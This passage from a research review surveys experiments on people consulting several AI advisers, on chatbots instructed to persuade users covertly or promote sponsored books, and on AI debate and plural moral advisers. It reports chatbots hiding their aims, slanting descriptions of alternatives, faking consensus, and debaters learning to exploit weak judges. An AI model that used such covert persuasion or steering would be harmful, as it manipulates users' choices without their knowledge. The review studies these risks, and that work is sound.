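The averages don't show how much results differed between cases. Tsuchiya and Baba looked at predictions where a participant's first answer differed from the panel majority's. They calculated how often participants who started out wrong switched to the panel's right answer, and how often those who started out right kept their answer when the panel was wrong. Underreliance lowers the first rate and overreliance lowers the second. An ideal user would score 100% on both, and someone who always followed the panel would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

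In each cell below, the first figure is the rate of accepting right advice and the second is the rate of resisting wrong advice.

| How the advisers voted | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 59%, 49% | 36%, 73% | 42%, 56% |
| 3–0 | 90%, 21% | 54%, 42% | 59%, 32% |
| 2–1 | 46%, 60% | 31%, 75% | 37%, 65% |
| 5–0 | 99%, 20% | 68%, 58% | 63%, 44% |
| 4–1 | 80%, 51% | 35%, 50% | 43%, 62% |
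| 3–2 | 31%, 68% | 22%, 84% | 24%, 67% |

In the income task, participants with three advisers kept a correct first answer against a wrong panel 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60% when it was split. But participants who started out wrong were also less likely to accept right advice from a split panel (46% of the time) than from a unanimous one (90%). The other two tasks showed the same pattern with three advisers.

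With five advisers, one dissenter made participants less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a dissenter relieves pressure to conform. That seems right, but it is less clear that the dissenter improved decisions. Participants did not resist a wrong majority significantly more often after a 4–1 vote than after a unanimous one on any task. On the reoffending task, when participants initially disagreed with the panel, their final answers were right 67% of the time after a unanimous vote and 37% after a 4–1 vote.

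All these comparisons are limited because the advisers' disagreements were not randomly assigned. The advisers disagreed about different profiles from the ones they agreed on. A profile that misleads every adviser probably misleads people too, which would make a correct first answer harder to defend. Some of the gap between 21% and 60% may therefore come from differences between the profiles rather than from seeing an adviser dissent.

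Participants benefited least when the five AI advisers split 3–2. On all three tasks, they became more accurate after a 4–1 vote but did not improve significantly after a 3–2 vote. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload, but participants with five advisers did not rate the AI support as significantly more confusing than participants with one did.

Part of the explanation may be that a 3–2 vote contains little information. If the advisers are independent and equally accurate, each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other, so a 3–2 majority is worth the same as one adviser and is right 70% of the time. A 4–1 majority is right 92.7% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because a 2–1 majority is also worth one adviser, and participants did improve after 2–1 votes. They also gave a 3–2 majority less weight than a single adviser. On income, participants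 who started out wrong accepted right advice from a 3–2 majority 31% of the time, compared with 59% from a single adviser. This lower weight might be an overreaction to disagreement or a reasonable response to harder cases.

Confidence followed agreement closely. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants' average confidence in their income predictions rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after three advisers agreed, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after three advisers split. It fell from 3.79 to 3.17 after five advisers split 3–2. Confidence should change in roughly this way if the advisers are reasonably independent, but if they share their mistakes, a user will feel surest in some of the cases where all of them are wrong.

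### Evidence or social pressure

People may follow a unanimous panel because its agreement looks like evidence, or because they find dissent uncomfortable. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants gave a plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials when everyone else in the room had given it. They could see the right answer, so discomfort is a plausible explanation for at least some of their conformity. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants faced questions they often got wrong, and had good reason to think several advisers might know better.

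Participants' questionnaire answers mostly fit the idea that they treated agreement as evidence. Their average ratings of whether the AI felt pushy or put pressure on them were between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, and did not rise significantly with the number of advisers. A few participants did describe pressure, including one who wrote that when the panel formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

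Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves, switched their answers more often. Of 18 correlations, one for pressure and two for intelligence were significant. About one of the 18 would be significant by chance, so this is weak support for either explanation.

Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether advisers that seemed more like people would exert more social pressure. They recruited 88 more participants and gave them three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational tone. Neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly on any task, although a separate check with 61 people found that these advisers seemed to have more personality, with an average rating of 4.07 out of 6 against 1.39 for the plain version.

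With the human-like advisers, participants on the income task felt more strongly that they had made the decision on their own initiative (3.87, against 3.14 with the plain advisers). Those on the dating task thought the human-like advisers could save them more effort (4.19 against 3.30). Participants on the income task who felt more pressure from the human-like advisers also switched more often, which hints that some people are more susceptible than others. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

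### A second opinion on every question

When two chatbots disagree, their user has no majority to follow. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied this situation in *Does More Advice Help?*, which reports three experiments with 1,280 crowd workers. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. All of them saw an AI model's answers, 15 of which were correct, and some also saw a second opinion.

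Participants did not first give their own answer, so Lu and colleagues defined overreliance and underreliance more broadly than Tsuchiya and Baba did. They counted a final answer as overreliance if it matched the AI's wrong answer, and as underreliance if it differed from the AI's correct answer, whatever the participant thought at the start.

In the first experiment, the second opinions came from other crowd workers who had judged the same reviews. When these workers mostly agreed with the AI, a second opinion reduced overreliance by about 12 percentage points and increased underreliance by about 6. Accuracy did not change significantly, because the increase in underreliance applied to 15 reviews and the fall in overreliance to only five. If both effects stayed the same size, always showing a second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI was right less than 66% of the time, and would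 lower it if the AI was right more often.

Other participants saw second opinions from workers who usually disagreed with the AI. This disagreement led them to rely on the AI even less, although the AI's advice was good and the workers' advice was poor. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the workers who disagreed most were right about only 42% of the reviews, which is worse than chance, while those who mostly agreed with the AI were right about 72%.

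Participants relied less on the AI when a second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. When the second opinion agreed, they relied on the AI no more than participants who saw no second opinion. They seem to have been judging the AI's general quality instead of working out who was right about each review.

The second experiment tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. Lu and colleagues used the same workers' judgements but told half of the participants who saw them that they came from another AI model. This label made no significant difference overall. One group, which is especially relevant to people with two similar chatbots, believed they were seeing a second AI that mostly agreed with the first. Their underreliance rose, their overreliance did not fall significantly, and they were significantly less accurate than participants with no second opinion.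 Because the second opinions actually came from people, a real second AI could have had a different effect by making different mistakes.

Most participants in the first experiment must also have skimmed the reviews at best. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would have required a speed of about 2,000 words a minute. The results are therefore more informative about people who use advice to avoid reading something, as many chatbot users do, than about someone like Ruth comparing two answers about a move to another city. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, by contrast, had to pass a check on every adviser's explanation, and their sessions were expected to take about 50 minutes.

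### A second opinion on request

In ordinary life, people usually consult a second chatbot when they doubt the first. Lu and colleagues' third experiment gave some participants a button to request a second opinion, but only about a third of them ever used it. Across this whole group, including those who never used the button, underreliance still rose and overreliance did not fall significantly.

Results were more encouraging for 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and received opinions that mostly agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues matched them with participants of similar age, education and background who could not ask. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and their underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could easily be due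 to chance. Among 44 people who asked and received the poorer second opinions, underreliance rose again.

This comparison was exploratory, and people who seek a second opinion may differ from those who don't in ways that a survey doesn't record. The benefit also depends on people doubting the AI when it is wrong, and the 31 people were not very good at that. They asked for help on about 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

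*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check a chatbot's answers, found a similar problem. On questions the chatbot had answered correctly, participants who thought the question was difficult for a chatbot were more likely to reject its answer and so get the question wrong. Participants who consulted more AI sources did better on these questions, particularly when another AI confirmed the chatbot's answer. The confirmation helped because the chatbot was right, but a second AI that shared the first one's mistake would presumably be just as reassuring.

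### Several answers from one model

An easier way to get a second opinion is to ask the same chatbot again. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to several answers from one assistant. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages adapted from ChatGPT's answers. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

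When the passages agreed, almost everyone believed them. Among participants who had first given a different answer, 25 of 26 switched after reading two or three correct passages, and 15 of 16 switched after reading two or three incorrect ones. But 14 of 15 switched after reading just one passage, which left little room for additional passages to increase the rate.

Contradiction made people more independent. When three passages split two to one and the majority was right, 71% of participants who had started wrong switched to the majority's answer. When the majority was wrong, 69% of those who had started right switched to it. The groups were small (38 and 16 people), but the results resemble Lu and colleagues' finding that disagreement reduces reliance on both right and wrong advice.

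Lee and colleagues also asked participants three questions about what the passages said, starting with the main answer. Participants who had read contradictory passages did better on that first question and on the three overall, after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were right and which came first. The overall improvement was significant for people who read two passages, but not for those who read three. One possible reason is that three passages let readers go with the majority, whereas two contradictory ones give them a reason to look at the arguments. One participant who had read three passages reported being confident because Germany had come up twice.

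The order also mattered. People understood less when the first passage was wrong, which suggests that which assistant Ruth asks first may affect how she interprets the second one's answer. However, everyone in this study answered the same question about Nobel prizes, so the results may not apply to other subjects.

Seeing several AI answers does not necessarily make a mistake easier to spot. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people at a university a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers, one with the similarities highlighted. They found no significant effects on participants' trust or workload. In interviews, some participants said overlap made the model seem reliable, while one took the differences between answers as a sign that it knew a great deal.

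One question used by Swoopes and colleagues was a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. Keira, the oldest child in her family, has a brother. Clarissa, the youngest in hers, also has a brother, and Olive, the youngest in hers, has a sister. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but eight of the ten answers they reproduce begin by naming Keira. Anyone who went with the majority of those opening statements would get the puzzle wrong. A careful reader could have found the mistake, because two of the eight go on to reason correctly that Clarissa has an elder brother, which contradicts their own first sentence.

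People sometimes notice such contradictions. In a small study of ChatGPT users described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant rejected an answer after seeing that ChatGPT had been inconsistent on simple questions. But participants more often went along with its mistakes. Their final answers matched a wrong answer from ChatGPT in nine cases and differed from it in four.

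### How many to ask, and whether to show dissent

Unlike a second adviser, a third can break a tie. This may be why Tsuchiya and Baba found gains with three advisers while Lu and colleagues found none with two, although the tasks and instructions were also very different. When two assistants disagree about a fact, a third opinion is worth getting if it is likely to be independent. These experiments give little reason to consult a fourth or fifth.

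Whether a system should draw attention to dissent depends on how reliable its majority is. If the split itself caused the differences in the income results for three advisers, seeing a dissenter would save 39 correct answers in every 100 cases where the majority is wrong and the user started out right. It would also prevent 44 corrections in every 100 cases where the majority is right and the user started out wrong. Showing dissent would then improve accuracy only if the majority was wrong in more than about 53% of the cases where the user initially disagreed with it. On the other two tasks, the threshold is about 40%.

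Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that systems highlight minority views to encourage reflection. Their results support this as a way to reduce blind agreement, but designers should not assume it will also improve decisions. Lu and colleagues suggest giving reasons with the second opinion, so that users can judge who is right. Reasons alone may not be enough, since Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers all explained their predictions and participants still rejected much of the good advice from split panels. Telling users what the disagreement depends on and how to check it would probably help more. In Ruth's dispute over the rent, a link to current listings would be more useful than two well-written explanations.

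There is less support for letting users decide when to get a second opinion. People who choose when to get one avoid unnecessary contradictions when the first answer is right, but they also miss useful ones when they feel sure of a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues propose that a system could instead offer a second opinion when the first model's confidence is low. They did not test this, and it would work only if the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

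### How these experiments differ from everyday advice

Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees were all equally accurate, whereas real chatbots differ in accuracy and share many of their mistakes. If people respond to unanimous chatbots as strongly as the participants responded to unanimous trees, they may follow wrong unanimous advice more often than the experiment suggests.

Participants also couldn't question the advisers, whereas Ruth can show her usual chatbot the savings assistant's estimate and ask why its own is lower. The answer might reveal that one of them used figures for the wrong part of Bristol. This could make disagreement much more useful, but one assistant might simply adopt the other's estimate, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the estimate is right.

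The participants, mostly online workers in Asia, were also unfamiliar with the tasks. They predicted whether Americans in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 and whether people in Florida would reoffend, and saw the right answers only for three practice cases. They had no personal stake in the strangers' incomes. People may follow a panel less readily on subjects they know well, such as their own finances. They may also learn over months which assistant to trust on which subject, and a 50-minute session is too short to test this.

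The most important difference between these panels and assistant pluralism is that none of the panels' advisers had anything to gain. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to assistant pluralism. In one of its experiments, 263 participants made decisions with help from a person or a language model instructed to persuade them of a randomly assigned position. The human advisers argued against their own first answer 48% of the time. But each participant had only one adviser, and the adviser's position was random rather than based on a consistent commercial interest.

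Researchers could use a panel of advisers with interests to test whether people give less weight to agreement between two letting agents' assistants, which both gain from a higher rent, than to agreement between a letting agent's assistant and a savings assistant. They could not test this with a panel of decision trees, which have no interests.

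## How several assistants can persuade or manipulate a user

An AI system that argues for a position or promotes a product can easily change people's minds, and several experiments since 2025 have measured the size of this effect. Most of them gave each participant a single AI. In the few that used several, adding AIs on the same side sometimes persuaded people more without adding any arguments. Having AIs on opposite sides prevented some of the harm that a single adviser caused when it was wrong.

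### Good reasons and other means

If the jobs site's assistant tells Ruth that the Bristol hospital would pay her £3,000 a year more than she earns now, it gives her a reason to take the job. She can check the figure and decide what it is worth to her, and it remains a good reason even though the site earns a fee. Manipulation instead changes her choice by bypassing her judgement, often in a way that works only while she doesn't notice it. An assistant can hide its motive so that she doesn't discount its advice, or select true statements that together mislead her. A provider with several assistants can also fake a consensus by making one source look like many.

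An assistant can hide its motive for a recommendation and still give the user the information she needs to choose well. Ruth asks a chatbot to recommend a removals firm, and it names one that has paid for the mention. If the chatbot tells her about the payment and compares the firm's prices and complaints with those of its competitors, it is advertising without manipulating her. If it hides the payment but gives the same comparison, she can still choose well. If it discloses the payment but leaves out the complaints, she may well choose badly. A rule that required only a "sponsored" label would forbid hiding the payment but allow leaving out the complaints, which is more harmful.

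Suppose one provider runs three assistants under different names, and all three recommend the same firm to Ruth. Every statement they make may be true, but their agreement is no better evidence than a single answer, because she has heard one opinion three times. Three unrelated companies that build on the same model can give her the same false impression of independent agreement. "Manipulation" seems the wrong word for this second case, since nobody arranged it, but she is just as likely to be misled.

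A chatbot may persuade people less when they can read its hidden instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. At least 98% of each group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

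About half of the influence therefore depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was trying to do. The rest remained when they did know, perhaps because the chatbot had also given them some good reasons. This split is approximate, because people who learn that a campaign tried to hide its purpose may reject sound arguments along with bad ones. Participants who read the instructions did argue back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

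Selective evidence is harder to expose because it may contain no false statements. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested whether models can persuade by choosing what to reveal, much as the jobs site did with its screening test. Stronger models were generally better at it, and training brought a small Llama model close to much larger ones. The listeners were also language models, so the results show that an assistant can learn this skill, but not how well it would work on Ruth.

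### Assistants on the same side

The closest experiment to a manufactured consensus is in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* by Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), which appeared in a journal in November 2025. In it, 94 people (93 by another count in the paper) talked with one, three or five AI agents about whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents took the participant's side on one question and opposed it on the other. Every group heard the same arguments, either all from a single agent or from three or five agents taking turns.

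When the agents disagreed with them, participants with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those with one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large given that the extra agents added no new arguments. However, three agents moved people significantly more than one did when the topic was video games, but not when it was self-driving cars.

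Five agents did not have a significantly larger effect than one. Song and colleagues write that more people in the five-agent group rejected the agents' arguments, and they suggest that hearing five agents agree made people want to defend their independence. But they report no test of whether rejection was more common with five agents than with three, and participants' own accounts suggest the opposite: when the agents opposed them, 18% of participants with one agent described some change of opinion, compared with 29% with three and 37% with five. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average, and in some analyses younger people were easier to influence.

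Several assistants that agree with a user can also make the user's existing view more extreme. Participants' opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points when five agents agreed with them, 0.13 points when three did, and 0.25 points when only one did. The one-agent result did not differ significantly from either of the others, so these groups do not show a steady increase with the number of agents.

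The extra agents seem to have influenced participants more through social pressure than through evidence. Participants who faced more agents did not rate the agents' information as more influential, but they felt more obliged to agree. With opposing agents, this feeling averaged 2.94 out of 7 for one agent, 3.85 for three and 3.75 for five. One participant described the five agents as a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI." Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, by contrast, reported little pressure when a panel agreed on a factual question. The difference may be partly because Song and colleagues' agents had names and cartoon faces and shared one chat, where a host announced that the others all agreed. Ruth's assistants are in separate apps, so she is less likely to feel left out, though she may still treat three matching answers as three pieces of evidence.

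An ally can help a persuader without making any arguments. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, recruited 480 people in Japan for a chat in which an AI encouraged them to eat more healthily. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu first raised doubts. In some groups it then accepted the advice at the third turn, and participants' own acceptance rose sharply at that point.

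People who saw Yuu give in did not change their attitudes significantly more than people who talked to the persuader alone, despite what the paper's title suggests. A Yuu that stayed sceptical had a clearer effect. The table shows how far attitudes shifted on a five-point scale, compared with the group that had no Yuu.

| Second AI in the chat | Attitude change compared with no second AI |
|---|---|
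| Chats with the participant first, then gives in | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Gives in, with no chat beforehand | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Chats with the participant first, then stays sceptical | −0.36 |

A company could plant a fake fellow shopper that always ends up agreeing to buy, but this experiment gives little evidence that this would increase sales. It better supports having a sceptical assistant present when another is selling something. Scepticism isn't always useful, though, since the persuader here was recommending regular, balanced meals and the sceptic made people less willing to eat them.

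Sasaki and Inaba also describe a 2009 experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues in which adding more one-sided persuaders made people feel alienated and persuaded fewer of them. This is some outside evidence that using many persuaders can backfire, although the software of 2009 was very different from current chatbots.

### Assistants on opposite sides

If two assistants argue for opposite choices and are equally persuasive, their user might end up better informed but with the same opinion she started with. Whether they are equally persuasive depends partly on what makes an AI persuasive.

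*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI moved people's views about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, on a 100-point scale. Champion debaters moved them about 8 points more, even though they had chosen the questions and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of an original 12.9-point effect on opinion remained among the people who could be reached.

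The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made an average of about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at detecting when a persuader had said something false.

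Each of these conversations had only one persuader, but the results suggest how a contest between assistants could go wrong. The unrestricted AI was about 4 points more persuasive than the restricted one. Suppose the letting agent's assistant gives Ruth a long answer containing dozens of claims, and her savings assistant replies in three sentences. If the effects of opposing persuaders simply subtracted, Ruth would end up about 4 points closer to the more talkative assistant's position, whichever assistant was right. It can also take a paragraph to correct a false claim made in one line.

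In experiments on AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers compare the result with that of a "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that is right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. But in 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters improved the results. Kenton and colleagues tested debates without hidden information the same year, and judges did not consistently do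 better than when they answered alone.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. The 68 judges, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus, could question the AI systems over three rounds. The last two rows of the table combine results that the paper reports separately for judges who were initially right and those who were initially wrong.

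| What the judge heard | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed AI debaters | 63% | 70% |
| One AI adviser | 61% | 60% |
| One adviser, when it argued for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, when it argued for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |

A single adviser was very helpful when it was right but very harmful when it was wrong, while debate gave a safer result between the two. By these figures, a user would do better with one adviser only if it argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time. A second, opposing assistant therefore protects well against an adviser that might be dishonest, but it can make a reliable one less useful. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about 5 points for sceptical judges, though the smaller difference could have been due to chance.

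Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% right, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below 50%, so even random guessing would have raised its score. It finished only about 9 points above the single-adviser group, and with roughly 80 to 90 people in each (the numbers that the percentages imply), that gap could easily arise by chance. The judges' confidence was still a useful guide to their accuracy. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

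In both experiments the debaters were copies of the same model. They took equal numbers of turns, and Carro and colleagues told them to stay within 100 words each time. Both sides were therefore about equally fluent, which favours the truth. We can't tell from these results what happens when a bank can afford a better model than a tenants' charity can. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings suggest that the better-equipped side would have an advantage unless the user or the interface gave both sides the same space. Ruth can give them equal space by asking each assistant for its three strongest points in 100 words, along with the evidence for each.

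Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters to convince a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

This matters if Ruth wants a coordinator to read both sides' arguments for her. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Google's small Gemma model from 72% to 48%. Most of the other models' accuracy did not change significantly. A coordinator that is weaker than the assistants it compares may be easier to mislead than Ruth is.

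### Assistants with something to sell

The most direct evidence on commercial steering is an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The last column shows how well participants identified the promoted books afterwards, as the percentage of their picks that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

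| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

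People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so putting sponsored books first made little difference. A chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled the rate. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. When the chatbot also had instructions to hide its aim, 15% said so.

The chatbots rarely invented facts. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an ordinary one, and they added doubts and warnings to their descriptions of the alternatives. Choosing a sponsored book was more closely associated with these warnings and with flat descriptions of other books than with praise for the sponsored ones. The models chose their own techniques in each conversation, so the association doesn't prove that the warnings caused the choices, but it suggests that a user who checks only what an assistant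 says about the book it promotes will miss much of the slant.

Participants mostly stood by their choices. Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book, and the share who kept the book did not differ significantly between groups. After learning which books had been sponsored, a net 5% or so of the people in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others. The experiment therefore measures how far a chatbot can steer people, but not how much harm it does. A real sponsor might pay most to promote the products that would sell worst on their merits.

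The "Sponsored" labels reduced sponsored choices by only 6 points, which was not significant, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure halved the effect of their chatbot. One possible reason is that the label identified the products but left people to work out how the chatbot would argue for them, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the chatbot's instructions. The topics were also very different, and people may not mind much if a sponsor influences which novel they read.

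The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded, so choosing a different brand of chatbot would not have protected anyone. A second chatbot with a different sponsor might help more, since it would have a reason to praise books that the first had passed over. But both would have a reason to criticize a book that nobody sponsored. If Ruth asked two sponsored assistants about removals, each could argue for a different expensive firm without mentioning that she could hire a van. The doctor faced the same problem with the generic drug.

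An assistant can also favour its own provider. If Google's assistant recommended a Google product, there would be no outside payment to label, and the provider could sincerely believe that its product was the best. Some of this bias may arise without any instruction, like the leniency of Kim and colleagues' markers towards their own company's models, although lenient marking is quite different from selling someone a product. To detect the bias, a user would have to compare the assistant's advice with a rival's.

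Training may help users resist persuasion by AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a 2026 study, participants who had first played the part of a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than a control group. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. In one scenario, an AI recommended a hotel ethically, and trained participants rated it as more truthful than untrained participants did, so the training did not simply make people cynical.

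### Whether a rival makes an adviser more honest

In the experiments so far, each AI's instructions did not depend on whether the user had another source of advice. A real adviser may behave differently if it expects a rival. In some of the economic models, competition forces an adviser to reveal more, while in others it gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate or discourage further questions.

In *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* (2015), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that human advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. Most people hope for the opposite when they tell a salesman that they are looking elsewhere. An adviser might feel less responsible for a client who can ask someone else, or might push harder because they expect the client to discount the advice.

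The finding does not apply directly to AI. A chatbot usually can't detect that its user has asked another one unless she mentions it or pastes in the other answer. If the cause was a feeling of reduced responsibility, a language model may have no equivalent. But models are trained on human writing and may reproduce the way a salesman talks when he hears about a competitor. The people who write the system prompts could also respond as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers did, and excuse a sales pitch because customers can always compare.

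Training could produce a similar result even if no one excuses anything. El and Zou's models became somewhat more harmful after learning to win an audience's approval, but the experiment did not compare models that faced a rival with models that did not, so it can't show that rivalry caused the increase.

As an easy precaution until someone tests this on sales chatbots, Ruth can ask each assistant for its advice before she mentions the others, then show it what they recommended. If the jobs site's assistant answers with a fact she can check, the comparison has helped her. If it becomes vague and discouraging about staying in Leeds, it is treating that option the way the book-selling chatbots treated unsponsored books.

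## Disagreement about values and the choice of whom to trust

Suppose Ruth's assistants have agreed on the rent and disclosed their fees but still give her opposite advice. One advises her to take the job in Bristol because she will otherwise regret never trying that career. Another recommends staying in Leeds because her father is 78 and lives nearby. No listing or contract will show which of them is right. Some philosophers think the disagreement itself can help her, though she could instead keep looking for an assistant that has the right answer.

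### Several outlooks instead of one oracle

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose that people think through moral questions with several AIs, each with its own outlook. One might argue like the Stoic Epictetus, another like Confucius, and others like more modern thinkers. They would debate the user and possibly one another, and the user would decide.

The argument starts from how little anyone knows about morality. In experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people condemned a taboo act, failed to find a reason for condemning it, and often stuck to their verdict anyway. If people understand their own moral judgement so poorly, engineers can hardly write it into a machine. Nor could anyone check a machine's moral answers without already knowing the right ones. People who simply obeyed such a machine would also get out of practice at moral judgement and become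 less able to notice its mistakes.

A more modest assistant would leave the decision to the user, but Volkman and Gabriels see a dilemma here too. If the assistant only helps people act consistently on the values they already have, it may make someone with bad values more consistently wrong. If it steers people towards better values, it has to assume which values are better, and a user who doesn't share them can only obey it or ignore it.

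Lara and Deckers suggested a way around this in 2020, and Lara developed it in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. Their assistant would stay neutral and ask probing questions, as Socrates did. Volkman and Gabriels like the idea but find the assistant too bland. They point out that Socrates had opinions, and they think a questioner without any can teach someone to argue but has little to offer on what is worth caring about.

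They conclude that no single machine is enough, whether neutral or opinionated, because moral understanding has grown through argument between people with different outlooks. Science similarly relies on researchers who each favour their own hypothesis and expose one another's biases. They write that no competent philosopher would say, "Read this one book, and you'll know all about morality." They would judge their system by how clearly, cogently and sensitively its user takes part in the argument, as a teacher judges a philosophy student.

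The comparison with science is limited, because experiments can settle many scientific disputes but not what Ruth owes her father. Volkman and Gabriels can accept that, because they promise better reasoning rather than agreement.

Building such interlocutors looks feasible. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes a version of GPT-3 further trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers, some of them Dennett scholars, could not reliably tell its answers from his. It may be harder to give the interlocutors really different outlooks. Since today's models reason so similarly, a general chatbot that plays Confucius and then Epictetus might give Ruth advice in different styles but with the same priorities.

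### Confusion, agreeable voices and dependence

Volkman and Gabriels themselves raise the objection that a "bewildering array of competing perspectives" could make moral improvement harder. They reply that philosophers are supposed to make things harder, because people become skilled by struggling with a question. That answer suits someone who hopes to become wiser over the years, but Ruth may have to reply to the hospital by Friday. She could probably get much of the benefit from hearing two outlooks that differ on what troubles her, one that puts family duties first and one that gives more weight to a person's own projects.

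A user can also pick whichever assistant agrees with her. If five assistants with different outlooks each have an independent 50% chance of favouring the move, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Ruth can then follow that assistant's advice and feel that she has consulted widely.

Lang has a related doubt about advisers with a fixed creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. It is unclear why someone would choose such an adviser without already being at least partly convinced of its creed, and it might even be irrational to choose an adviser that ignores one's values. The adviser also can't change its mind, so if its user begins to doubt the creed, it can only defend it.

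The plural design addresses part of this problem. A user who talks to several assistants doesn't have to accept any of their outlooks first, and if the assistants debate one another, she will hear objections to the one she favours. But somebody has to decide which outlooks to include. If the provider lets users remove the ones they dislike, they can end up with only those they find agreeable.

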